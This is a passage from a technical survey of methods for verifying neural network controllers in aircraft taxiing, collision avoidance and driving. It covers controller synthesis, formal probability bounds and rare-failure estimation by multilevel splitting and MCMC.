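The taxiing guard discards any image that fails its check. DeepDECS, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, keeps the input and lets the controller respond differently depending on the check's result. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for networks that sort inputs into classes, and uses two checks. One requires the network's confidence, after a statistical correction, to be at least 80%. The other requires proof that no small change to the input would alter the class, which is a simple case of bounding a network's outputs over a region.

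With $n$ checks there are $2^n$ combinations of results. DeepDECS sorts the test inputs by combination and makes a confusion matrix $C_v$ for each combination $v$. The probability that an input of true class $k$ receives estimate $\hat k$ and result $v$ is then

$$p(\hat k, v \mid k) = \frac{C_v[k,\hat k]}{\text{number of test inputs of class } k}.$$

The denominator counts inputs whatever their check results, so the probabilities for each true class add up to 1. (The paper's numerical example divides by the number of inputs in each subset instead, so they add up to 2.) DeepDECS multiplies these probabilities into a Markov chain that an engineer has written for a system with perfect perception.

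One example is a mobile robot that has to decide at each stop whether to go on or wait for another moving object to pass. Calinescu and colleagues tested its network on 49,000 simulated situations. In their model, a quarter of encounters would lead to a collision if the robot went on. The formula above then gives the following probabilities when the robot uses only the confidence check:

| Network's estimate | Confidence check | Probability that the robot is on a collision course |
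|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 82% |
| Collision course | Failed | 46% |
| Clear | Failed | 10% |
| Clear | Passed | 1.8% |

The robot can go on when the check passes and wait more often when it fails. Without the check, its only information about reliability would be that 3.9% of "clear" estimates are wrong.

To find good controllers, the researchers varied the probability of waiting in each of the four cases from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and used PRISM to calculate the collision probability and travel time for every combination. They dropped any controller with less than a 90% chance of avoiding a collision, and any that another controller matched or beat on both measures. The remaining controllers performed closer to those for perfect perception than the best controllers without a check did, and using both checks helped slightly more. An extra check cannot make the best controller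 worse, because a controller can be designed to ignore it.

These gains depend on the same independence assumption as the taxiing model. After each wait, the robot's model draws a situation and an estimate independently of the previous ones. If the same object stayed in view and the network kept misjudging it, waiting would help less than the model predicts.

### NASA's simulated taxiing runs

Researchers at NASA and Boeing tested the same kind of taxiing system on whole runs in a flight simulator, with the network in the loop. In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues used SYSAI, a NASA tool that fits a statistical model to completed runs and uses it to choose the next ones, mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They recorded the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line in each run.

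In one experiment, every run lasted 1,500 images and started from the same position and heading, but the camera settings varied. Images that were too bright or had too little contrast caused the aircraft to drive off the runway, usually to the left. In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, almost all departures are to the right. The two studies may have used different versions of the network, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, a failure that occurs only under particular camera settings can differ greatly from the average behaviour that a pooled matrix describes.

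The network was trained on images of the runway at 9 a.m. Its success rate was high from then until about 1 p.m. and then dropped sharply, apparently because part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. In another experiment, the researchers put a black square of 10 pixels on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in most places but caused large deviations near the horizon and the front wheel.

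Shadows, wrong camera settings and dirt all last for many frames, which makes successive inputs dependent. Each simulated run includes this dependence, as long as the disturbances are realistic. *SAVER* also tested TaxiNet by sampling, but it used random pixel noise, which does not imitate a shadow.

The NASA results do not give an overall failure probability. SYSAI selects runs near the safety boundary, so the share of failures among them is a poor estimate of the failure rate in normal operation. To combine the success rates for different times of day into one figure, a tester would need to know how many aircraft taxi at each hour.

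Simulation is also slow. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a 2024 follow-up by He and Schumann, reports that each run takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time. If the failure probability were 1%, estimating it with a relative error of 10% would take about 9,900 independent runs, or three weeks on one simulator. The paper also compares two networks, both of which steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller compensated for their errors. The networks made their largest errors in different positions, so He and Schumann propose a monitor that switches to whichever network performs better in the current conditions, or to a conventional backup if neither is good enough.

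## Neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions

ACAS X is a family of systems that issue instructions, called advisories, when another aircraft comes dangerously close. They look up each advisory in a table that engineers computed in advance. The table for turns takes about 2 gigabytes, which can be too much for a small drone's electronics, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than a thousandth of the space.

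These networks receive a few numbers instead of a camera image, so a formal verifier can find every advisory that a network could issue in a region of its input space. Testers don't need to estimate error rates from labelled images, which they had to do for the taxiing aircraft. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) use such a verifier in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* to compute an upper bound on the closed loop's failure probability. Their networks are research prototypes loosely modelled on ACAS X.

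### Inputs and advisories

The networks control only climbing and descending. Once per second, they receive the height of the other aircraft (the intruder) relative to their own aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time $\tau$ until the two are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The nine possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and eight others that range from "do not climb" to a descent or climb of at least 2,500 feet per minute. A run fails if it ends in a near mid-air collision, which means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when $\tau$ reaches zero.

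The previous advisory is also an input, so that the system can avoid needless reversals. Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, so each output determines which network runs next. The outputs also affect later inputs by moving the aircraft, but more slowly. In the model that Katz and colleagues use, the aircraft responds to an advisory one second late, so the advisory changes the choice of network first. The loop is a Markov chain only if its state includes the previous advisory.

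### An upper bound computed backwards in time

The rest of the model is random. Each second, the intruder accelerates upwards or downwards at one eighth of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability. The aircraft with the network accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time while an advisory other than "clear of conflict" is in force.

The method has four steps:

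1. Divide the input space into boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell $c$, use the verifier to find the set $A_c$ of all advisories that the network could issue somewhere in the cell.
3. For each advisory $a$ in $A_c$ and each random outcome $i$, find the set $C_i(c,a)$ of cells that the aircraft could reach from somewhere in $c$.
4. Start at $\tau = 0$ and calculate a bound $\bar u(c)$ on the failure probability for each cell, working backwards to $\tau = 40$ seconds.

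Cells that overlap the collision region at $\tau = 0$ have $\bar u(c) = 1$, and the other cells at $\tau = 0$ have $\bar u(c) = 0$. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the bound for every earlier cell is

$$\bar u(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} \bar u(c').$$

The taxiing model had a similar recursion, but without the two maxima. Here the outer maximum takes the most dangerous advisory possible in the cell, and the inner one takes the most dangerous cell that each outcome can lead to. For any state in the cell, the network's advisory is in $A_c$ and the next state is in a cell from $C_i(c,a)$. So if the bounds one second later are high enough, this one is too.

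The cells and advisories form a Markov decision process, like the racing game that Gros and colleagues simulated. Unlike their estimates, the recursion gives an upper bound for every starting state in a continuous space, with no sampling error.

### Why a cell on a decision boundary makes the bound loose

Suppose only one step remains, and let $h$ be the intruder's height in feet relative to the aircraft the network advises. A run fails if $h$ ends up strictly between −100 and 100. The network advises a descent if $h \ge 0$ and a climb if $h < 0$. The aircraft moves 100 feet in the advised direction with probability 0.8 and 100 feet in the opposite direction with probability 0.2, while the intruder stays level. From any $h$ between −50 and 150, the failure probability is at most 0.2, because the run can fail only if the aircraft moves opposite to the advice.

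Now treat this whole range as one cell. It crosses the network's decision boundary at $h = 0$, so $A_c$ contains both advisories. If the aircraft descends as advised, $h$ ends up somewhere between 50 and 250, which overlaps the collision region. If it climbs by mistake, $h$ ends up between −150 and 50, which also overlaps it. The bound is therefore

$$\bar u(c) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.$$

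The calculation combined a descent with heights below zero, where the network never advises descending. Splitting the cell at $h = 0$ removes this error. In the upper half, the only possible advisory is a descent, which takes $h$ to between 100 and 250 and so avoids a collision. A collision is possible only after the wrong movement, so the bound is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. The lower half has the same bound.

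A cell can also be too large even if it doesn't cross a decision boundary. For example, the network always advises a descent in the cell from 50 to 250 feet. The wrong movement takes this cell to between −50 and 150 feet. The bound is therefore 0.2 for the whole cell, although a collision is impossible from 200 feet upwards. Many such small errors can add up over 40 steps.

### Splitting cells where it matters

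Making all cells very small would reduce both kinds of error but take a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues instead start with one cell for the entire input space and split it only where the verifier finds more than one possible advisory. Before calling the verifier, the program evaluates the network at the cell's corners. If the advisories there differ, it immediately splits the cell along only the dimensions in which they differ. This took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

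These splits follow the network's decision boundaries and leave large cells elsewhere. The program therefore splits cells again during the backward calculation, using an idea from state abstraction, which groups similar states into large cells and keeps small cells where the differences matter. The program splits a cell if a single outcome from that cell could lead to cells with very different bounds. It can also split a cell when the possible advisories lead to very different bounds.

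Katz and colleagues first tested the method on a simpler problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The bounds are for the most dangerous starting cell at 40 seconds:

| Splitting rule | Cells | Computing time on 5 cores | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundaries only | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 100% |
| Also where next bounds differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 4 minutes | 100% |
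| Same, with a limit of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 37.2% |
| Same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 3.05% |
| Also where advisories' bounds differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 1 hour 46 minutes | 2.68% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting cells whose possible next states differed in how dangerous they were. Knowing the network's advisories precisely was not enough to get a useful bound. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

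For the full problem, the upper bound was 6.05% after about ten days on nine processor cores. This bound is for the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 4.73%. Neither figure is an average over real encounters, so the collision rate in actual traffic could be much lower.

Katz and colleagues also simulated 1,000 runs from various starting points to see how loose the bounds were. The simulated failure probabilities were lower than the bounds but followed the same pattern. With 1,000 runs and a failure probability of 4%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so this comparison can detect only very loose bounds.

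The method works best for networks with few inputs, because halving a cell in every dimension produces 16 cells with four inputs and 1,024 with ten. Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale to images.

### Single inputs and worst cases

Most earlier formal work on these networks checked one output at a time, for example whether a network always issues an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a single output is safe, given a distribution of inputs. Their method does not cover a closed loop.

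A network can fail checks on single inputs and still avoid collisions. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that issue turn advisories for small drones. It first tests local robustness, which here means that a network gives the expected advisory throughout a region and not only at the training points in it. In a sample of regions away from the decision boundaries, the median network gave the expected advisory in 99.66% of the volume, and the worst of the 45 networks in 67.03%.

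Irfan and colleagues then analyzed the closed loop with reachability analysis, which finds all states the system could enter. The result was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million they proved that no collision was possible. The aircraft were always at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reached the same height. This is probably because the network issues a new advisory every second, and a wrong turn changes the heading by only about three degrees in that time.

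This proof assumes that both aircraft fly at constant speeds, the intruder never turns, and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. When Irfan and colleagues allowed errors of 0.1° per second in the turn rates, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. With errors of 0.2° per second it fell to 475 feet, below the required 500, so the proof failed. The system might still be safe with errors that large, because the cells make the computed reachable region larger than the true one.

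Reachability analysis also ignores how likely each sequence of events is. Replacing the weighted sum in the recursion above with a maximum over all outcomes with positive probability gives 1 if any sequence could lead to a collision and 0 otherwise. In the model of Katz and colleagues, the probability that an aircraft accelerates against its advisories for 20 seconds in a row is about $10^{-14}$. A reachability analysis would treat this like a common event and probably classify the whole system as unsafe.

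### How the random model changes the result

Katz and colleagues call their model of the aircraft's response conservative, but it is conservative only in some respects. For the milder advisories, its accelerations average a quarter of $g$ in the advised direction. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard pilot model has the same acceleration, but its pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory, compared with one second in Katz and colleagues' model.

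The model also draws the aircraft's acceleration independently each second, so the probability of accelerating in the wrong direction for five given seconds in a row is $0.2^5$, or 0.03%. If a wrong acceleration were followed by another with probability 0.7, it would be $0.2 \times 0.7^4$, or 4.8%. A confused pilot may well keep accelerating the wrong way for several seconds, so the 6.05% bound could be too low for a real cockpit. Modeling this persistence would require adding to the state whether the pilot is currently following the advisory. This would roughly double the number of cells, but the verifier's results would still be valid because the network does not receive this information.

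The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre has studied how much pilots and sensors affect collision avoidance. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* simulates aircraft with TCAS II, the rule-based system in today's airliners, and with ACAS Xa, the table-based system intended to replace it. Neither system contains a neural network, but their advisories affect their later inputs, as a neural network's advisories would.

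Earlier safety studies usually simulated each encounter without sensor errors and added a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance. This method does not account for altimeter errors that change the advisories themselves. In one encounter between aircraft with ACAS Xa, where only one pilot responded, the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart in a simulation without errors. With sensor errors, the same encounter could end in a near mid-air collision, because the system advised a descending aircraft to descend faster instead of climbing. The combined altimeter error of two aircraft has a standard deviation of about 76 feet, so adding it afterwards would almost never turn a separation of 1,376 feet into a collision.

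When Stroeve simulated the altimeter errors inside the loop, the estimated collision probability for ACAS Xa rose by 63% in encounters with horizontal turns, 20% in those with changes in vertical speed and 10% in those with both. The increases for TCAS II were between 5.6% and 8.0%. ACAS Xa may have had larger increases because its designers tuned it with the simpler error model. These are relative changes over artificial sets of 50,000 encounters each, so they do not give a collision rate for real traffic.

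Each aircraft in these simulations also gets an altimeter bias at the start of an encounter and keeps it until the end, so the errors in its successive inputs do not cancel out.

Pilot behaviour usually had a larger effect than sensor errors. The size of the effect depended strongly on whether Stroeve modelled a pilot's choice to follow or ignore advisories once per encounter or separately for each new advisory. A slow response can be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored all advisories, but nearly collided when that pilot responded late, just as the system was reversing its advice.

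The collision rate also depends on how the intruder is assumed to fly. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million random encounters at equal height with networks that issue turn advisories. They report a collision rate of 0.0008%, or eight collisions, when the intruder flew straight, and a rate 50 to 75 times as high when it turned steadily at one of four fixed rates. They also describe these figures as collisions per million runs, but a million runs cannot contain 0.0008 collisions, so the percentages are more plausible. They considered full formal verification of this system out of reach at the time.

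### Lower bounds and feasible sizes

With an upper bound of 6.05%, the true failure probability could be 6% or much less. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) also compute a lower bound in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their method groups states by whether they meet certain linear conditions, such as $x + y \le 1$, instead of dividing the space into boxes. It starts with only the condition that defines an unsafe state.

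The program calculates an upper bound on the failure probability, which is the highest value these groups allow. It then collects paths to failure until their total probability exceeds a chosen limit, and checks whether the real network could follow all of them from one starting state. If it could, their total probability is a lower bound. If not, the program usually adds conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped, and repeats the calculation. The earlier *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) used the same approach without probabilities.

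The new method also allows events that cannot be assigned a probability, and assumes the worst case for them. It does not limit the length of a run. However, it requires states made up of whole numbers, so it cannot yet handle an aircraft's continuously varying height and speed.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the program on three planning tasks: stacking blocks, solving a sliding puzzle and transporting packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the program narrowed the bounds on the failure probability to within five percentage points of each other in 16 of 32 cases. For a network with 64 neurons per layer that stacked four blocks, it took about two hours to establish that the failure probability was between 17% and 19%. For several puzzle and transport networks, it ran out of time or memory with bounds of 10% and 100%,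 which give almost no information about the failure probability.

General-purpose model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five such tools, and only one tool finished, on a single case. The 16 cases that the new method completed are not evidence that it can handle rare failures, because the failure probability was at least 95% in ten of them and between 17% and 41% in the other six.

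## Rare failures of a single network found by Markov chain Monte Carlo

The bounds computed for the collision-avoidance networks were a few per cent at best, which is far too coarse for failures as rare as one in a million. Plain simulation needs about 100 million independent draws to estimate that rate with a 10% relative error. Multilevel splitting needs far fewer because it estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones.

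*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to networks whose outputs did not affect their next inputs. Each test input was one random vector, such as a photograph with random noise added. The only dependence was between successive draws of the sampling algorithm.

### A score and a sequence of levels

The method needs a distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, and a score $s(x)$ that rises as the network gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For an image classifier, let $z_i(x)$ be the network's output for class $i$, and let $c$ be the class it assigns to the image without noise. Webb and colleagues use

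$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c} z_i(x) - z_c(x),$$

which reaches zero when another class catches up with $c$. The violation probability $\nu = P(s(X) \ge 0)$ refers to a single random input, unlike the failure probability $\mu$ of a run.

Now choose levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. Any input that scores above one level also scores above all lower ones, so

$$\nu = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \mid s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

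If the levels are close enough together, every factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate number of samples. Independent draws from $p$ are enough for the first factor. The later factors require samples from $\pi_k$, the distribution of inputs whose score is at least $L_k$. The method uses MCMC to generate these samples because it cannot draw from $\pi_k$ directly.

### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

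The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm changes the current input $x$ slightly by drawing a proposal $x'$ from a distribution $g(x' \mid x)$. It accepts the proposal with probability

$$A_k(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x') \ge L_k\}\; g(x \mid x')}{p(x)\; g(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise keeps $x$ as the next draw. To see why this works, multiply the density of $x$ by the density of a move from $x$ to $x'$:

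$$\pi_k(x)\,g(x' \mid x)\,A_k(x' \mid x) = \min\big\{\pi_k(x)\,g(x' \mid x),\; \pi_k(x')\,g(x \mid x')\big\}.$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $x$ and $x'$. Moves from $x$ to $x'$ are therefore as frequent as moves back, so $\pi_k$ is a stationary distribution of the chain.

In the image tests, the noise was uniform within a box around the original image, and a step was as likely in one direction as in the opposite one. The algorithm therefore accepted the new image if it was still inside the box and scored at least $L_k$.

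### One level, step by step

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use a test problem whose exact answer is known. The input is a vector of standard normal noise, and the score is its component in one fixed direction minus a constant. If the constant is 4.75, the violation probability is one in a million. With 5,400 samples and levels of 0.1, splitting would proceed as follows:

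1. Draw 5,400 independent inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set $L_1$ at the 540th highest score, which will be about −3.47. The estimate of the first factor is 0.1.
3. Keep the 540 inputs that score at least $L_1$ and discard the rest. Draw 5,400 copies from those kept, so that each has ten copies on average.
4. Move every copy many times by Metropolis–Hastings, with $L_1$ as the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
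5. Set the next threshold at the 540th highest of the new scores and repeat.

The later thresholds will be about −2.43, −1.66, −1.03, −0.49 and 0. The algorithm never sets a threshold above zero, so the last factor is the share of samples that fail. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that for large samples, thresholds chosen this way give an estimate as precise as the best thresholds fixed in advance.

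If the network cannot fail, the thresholds keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, which was about $10^{-109}$ in one experiment, and report zero. A positive estimate always comes with a failing input, which proves that failure is possible, but an estimate of zero does not prove that the network cannot fail.

### The cost of correlated draws

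If the samples at each level were independent, the estimate of a factor of 0.1 from $N$ samples would have a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N$. The product of six independent estimates would have a relative variance of about $54/N$, because the relative variances approximately add. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so $N$ must be 5,400, the figure that *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) gives for this case. The six levels together take 32,400 samples, compared with 100 million for estimating the probability directly from independent draws.

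*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) found that factors between 0.1 and 0.3 from one level to the next are about equally efficient. By the same calculation, three levels with a factor of 0.01 each would need 89,100 samples.

In practice, MCMC samples are correlated, because copies of the same input may still resemble each other after they have moved. According to *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), the effective sample size at a level is $N/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ now measures this correlation rather than the spectral gap. With $\gamma = 3$, an example value from *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), the total rises fourfold to about 130,000. If the errors at different levels were also perfectly correlated, the standard errors would add instead of the variances, and the total would be about 780,000. *Bayesian updating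 and model class selection with Subset Simulation* (2015) notes that the correlation also tends to grow from level to level.

More moves per sample reduce the correlation, but the network has to process every proposed input. With 1,000 moves per sample, the five rounds of moves in the example take 27 million evaluations, about a quarter as many as plain Monte Carlo. The advantage is much greater for rarer failures. At a violation probability of $10^{-12}$, the same calculation gives about 120 million evaluations, compared with $10^{14}$ for plain Monte Carlo.

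Very small and very large moves also increase the correlation, because very small moves leave a sample close to where it started and the algorithm rejects most very large ones. Webb and colleagues adjusted the step size so that the algorithm accepted about 23% of proposals. Better moves cannot eliminate the variance, because Cérou and Guyader's formula for it contains a term that remains even when every moved sample is independent of its starting point. In the worked example, this is the $54/N$ term.

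### The tests of 2018

The first test used a network that takes six numbers and predicts whether two cars will collide. It is small enough for formal verifiers to handle. The other tests used image classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs.

| Test | Network | Samples per level | Moves per sample | Time for one estimate | Plain Monte Carlo |
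|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | Six inputs, 19 units in the last hidden layer | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 seconds | 10 billion draws in 3 minutes |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers of 256 | 10,000 | 100–2,000 | A few minutes | 5 billion draws in 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | About 2 million weights | 300 | Up to 2,000 | 5–15 minutes | 5 million draws in an hour |

The collision network came with 500 properties, each specifying the correct answer for a range of inputs. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of them but not the other 328. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned zero for the rest. Plain Monte Carlo missed eight of the 172. With no failure in 10 billion draws, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so those eight violations were probably rarer than that.

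For more common violations, the two methods agreed closely on both the collision network and the image classifiers. No such comparison was possible for the rarest violations, so Webb and colleagues checked that the estimates stabilized as they increased the number of moves. On MNIST, 250 moves were enough for an acceptable estimate. CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values, needed more moves.

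They also tracked a digit classifier during training that made it more resistant to noise of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The training reduced the violation probability for noise of up to 0.2, but for noise of up to 0.3, the network began to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data.

Webb and colleagues warn that the violation probability is the wrong measure if someone is trying to make the network fail. An attacker needs only one failing input, however improbable under random noise.

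### Gradients in 2023

Webb and colleagues treated the network as a black box and moved each sample in a random direction. Tit and colleagues instead used the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. Calculating this gradient for a neural network takes little extra computation.

A gradient is of little use with a hard threshold, since all uniform noise above the threshold is equally likely. Tit and colleagues therefore replaced the threshold with a gradual weight. Let $V(x) = \max\{0, -s(x)\}$ be the distance to failure, measured in score. They sample from

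$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\beta V(x)},$$

which is the ordinary input distribution at $\beta = 0$ and approaches the distribution of failing inputs as $\beta$ grows. For an increasing sequence $0 = \beta_0 < \beta_1 < \dots < \beta_K = \infty$, the violation probability is again a product:

$$\nu = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\beta_k}}\!\left[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(X)}\right].$$

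They tried two kinds of moves. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm takes a step that combines the gradient with random noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives each sample a random momentum and lets it follow the gradient for several steps. Both then accept or reject the result by a Metropolis rule.

On the test problem with the known answer, gradients helped only slightly at a violation probability of $10^{-6}$, but clearly at $10^{-12}$. On an MNIST network with a violation probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, the 2018 method needed at least 500 moves per sample to reach the reference value, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed about 10. On ResNet18, which classifies ordinary photographs and has about 11 million weights, the 2018 method returned zero in every setting tested, while the gradient methods estimated about $10^{-8}$. Underestimating the probability in this way is dangerous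 because a tester would conclude that the network was safe.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of gradients. On the hardest MNIST problem, the 2018 method used only 8 or 16 samples when it made 200 or more moves per sample, whereas Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples. Tit and colleagues also averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which makes a highly variable estimate look too low even if it is right on average. Their reference values for MNIST came from a long run of their own method. Plain simulation could check the easier MNIST problem, whose violation probability is $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, with about 600 million draws, but the harder one would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

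Both studies used networks that are small by today's standards. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) has since combined multilevel splitting with Langevin moves to estimate the probabilities of rare events in language models.

### From one input to a run

A violation probability of $10^{-16}$ for one photograph applies only to random noise on that photograph. A car's camera takes many different images, and Tit and colleagues note that a few inputs with little resistance to noise dominate the average. Suppose one in 10,000 images on a drive is so ambiguous that the network misclassifies it half the time. The average error rate is then at least 0.005% per image, however robust the network is on the others.

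The failure probability of a run cannot be calculated from the average error rate per image alone, even if that rate is correct, because it also depends on how the errors cluster and whether they carry the car out of its lane. Repeating the noise test at every step would not solve this, because new noise on each image does not reproduce dirt that stays on the lens, and the images would not change with the network's actions. A tester therefore has to apply splitting to whole runs.

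### Moving the whole vector of disturbances

One way is to treat a run as a single large input. Let $x$ contain the starting state and every disturbance up to the end of the run. Once $x$ is fixed, the simulator always produces the same run $\tau(x)$. In the lane-keeping example, the score is the greatest distance from the lane centre minus 1.5 metres:

$$s(x) = f(\tau(x)) - \gamma, \qquad \gamma = 1.5 \text{ m}.$$

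The 2018 algorithm can then estimate the failure probability $\mu$ without any change. Each move alters the disturbances slightly and reruns the whole simulation with the network in the loop. Engineers call this form of splitting subset simulation, after *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001).

If the disturbances have a standard normal distribution, the tester can use a proposal from Tit and colleagues' version without gradients:

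$$x' = \frac{x + \sigma z}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

where $z$ is fresh standard normal noise. This proposal preserves the normal distribution, so the algorithm only has to check whether the new run still reaches the threshold. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the new disturbances have a correlation of 0.995 with the old ones. Even if the algorithm accepted every move, the correlation would still be about 0.9 after 20 moves, and it would take about 460 to bring it down to 0.1.

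Each of these moves requires a complete run. With 1,000 moves per sample, the example with a probability of one in a million would take 27 million runs. At three minutes per run, as in NASA's taxiing simulator, that is about 150 years on one machine. Gradients could reduce the number of moves, but the tester would then need them from the simulator as well as from the network. Neural bridge sampling, the subject of the next section, also uses MCMC to move whole runs.

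### Copying partly completed runs

The other way is to save a run when it gets close to failure and continue it several times. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, describes this method for communication networks, which involve no neural network controller. A function of the simulator's state measures how close the system is to failing, and the tester chooses an increasing sequence of levels. The algorithm then works as follows:

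1. Simulate $M$ runs until each reaches the next level or the end time.
2. Save the complete state of every run that reaches the level. If $S$ runs do so, the estimate for this level is $S/M$.
3. Draw $M$ copies from the saved states at random and continue each one with fresh disturbances.
4. Repeat until the last level, which is failure itself, and multiply the estimates.

A Metropolis–Hastings step is unnecessary because the closed loop is a Markov chain, so a copy with fresh disturbances is a valid continuation of the run. The saved state must be complete, including any images the controller has stored and any gust or glare still in progress.

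Each continuation is only part of a run, so in the ideal case the example with six levels would take at most 32,400 partial runs, or up to two months on one machine at three minutes each. In practice it would take more, because copies of the same state share their whole past. The approximation that gave $54/N$ above, which López also uses, ignores this dependence.

López tested the method on a simulated wireless network. Random stress reduces the network's capacity, and delays grow as work piles up. A run fails if the delay stays at 100 milliseconds or more for five seconds. The system's state includes a counter of how long the delay has stayed that high, which makes the system a Markov chain. The four levels are a delay of 10 milliseconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds, 2.5 seconds at 100 milliseconds or more, and five seconds at 100 milliseconds or more. A similar counter would suit the driving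 systems in which a crash requires a long series of missed detections.

The computing budget was 5 million time steps, enough for about 4,167 complete runs of 60 seconds. With that budget, plain Monte Carlo cannot give a positive estimate of the failure probability below one in 4,167, or 0.024%. Splitting gave estimates several orders of magnitude lower.

Such small estimates may still be inaccurate. In a longer version of the study, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, López and Azarbahram (2026) calculate that their settings can produce estimates down to about $10^{-8}$. But those settings require only 20 runs to reach each level. If every level is hard to reach, their formulas imply that the estimate is about 20% too high on average, with a standard error of about half the true value. Copies that share a past would increase the error.

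López and Azarbahram also use the saved states to compare ways of restoring the network, by continuing from the same state under each one. A tester could compare two neural controllers this way, but the saved states come from runs under the first controller, so the comparison would not give the second controller's failure probability.

### Failures that splitting misses

Copying partly completed runs cannot change how they began. Suppose one run in 100,000 starts with a badly misted lens, and half of these runs fail. All other runs fail with a probability of one in a million, so the total failure probability is about six in a million. A first batch of 5,400 runs has only a 5% chance of including a run with a misted lens. If it includes none, no later copy can have a misted lens, and the estimate will be close to one in a million.

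If the batch does include one, the estimate may be nearly a hundred in a million. The estimates are therefore right on average but usually too low. Tit and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of rare-event estimation. Repeating the procedure may not reveal the problem, because five repetitions have a 76% chance of all missing the misted lens. Their estimates would then be similar, making the error look small.

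MCMC on the whole vector of disturbances can still change the lens in a later move. But it mixes poorly when failures form separate groups, such as departures to the left and to the right. At a high threshold, the runs between these groups score too low for the algorithm to accept them, so small moves cannot take a sample from one side to the other. Random copying may also eliminate a side that few samples represent.

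Both forms of splitting can miss failures if the score is unsuitable. Suppose the network misreads a rare road marking and suddenly steers off the road. The car stays near the lane centre until just before the failure, so a score based on distance from the centre does not show that the failure is close. The early levels tend to keep runs that drift slowly and discard most of those about to meet the marking.

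Levels that are too far apart can make the estimate zero. If only one run in 1,000 gets from one level to the next, 100 attempts have a 90% chance of producing no success. López therefore continues the attempts at each level until enough runs have succeeded or the computing budget is used up. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) similarly warns that too few samples per level can make the estimate very inaccurate.

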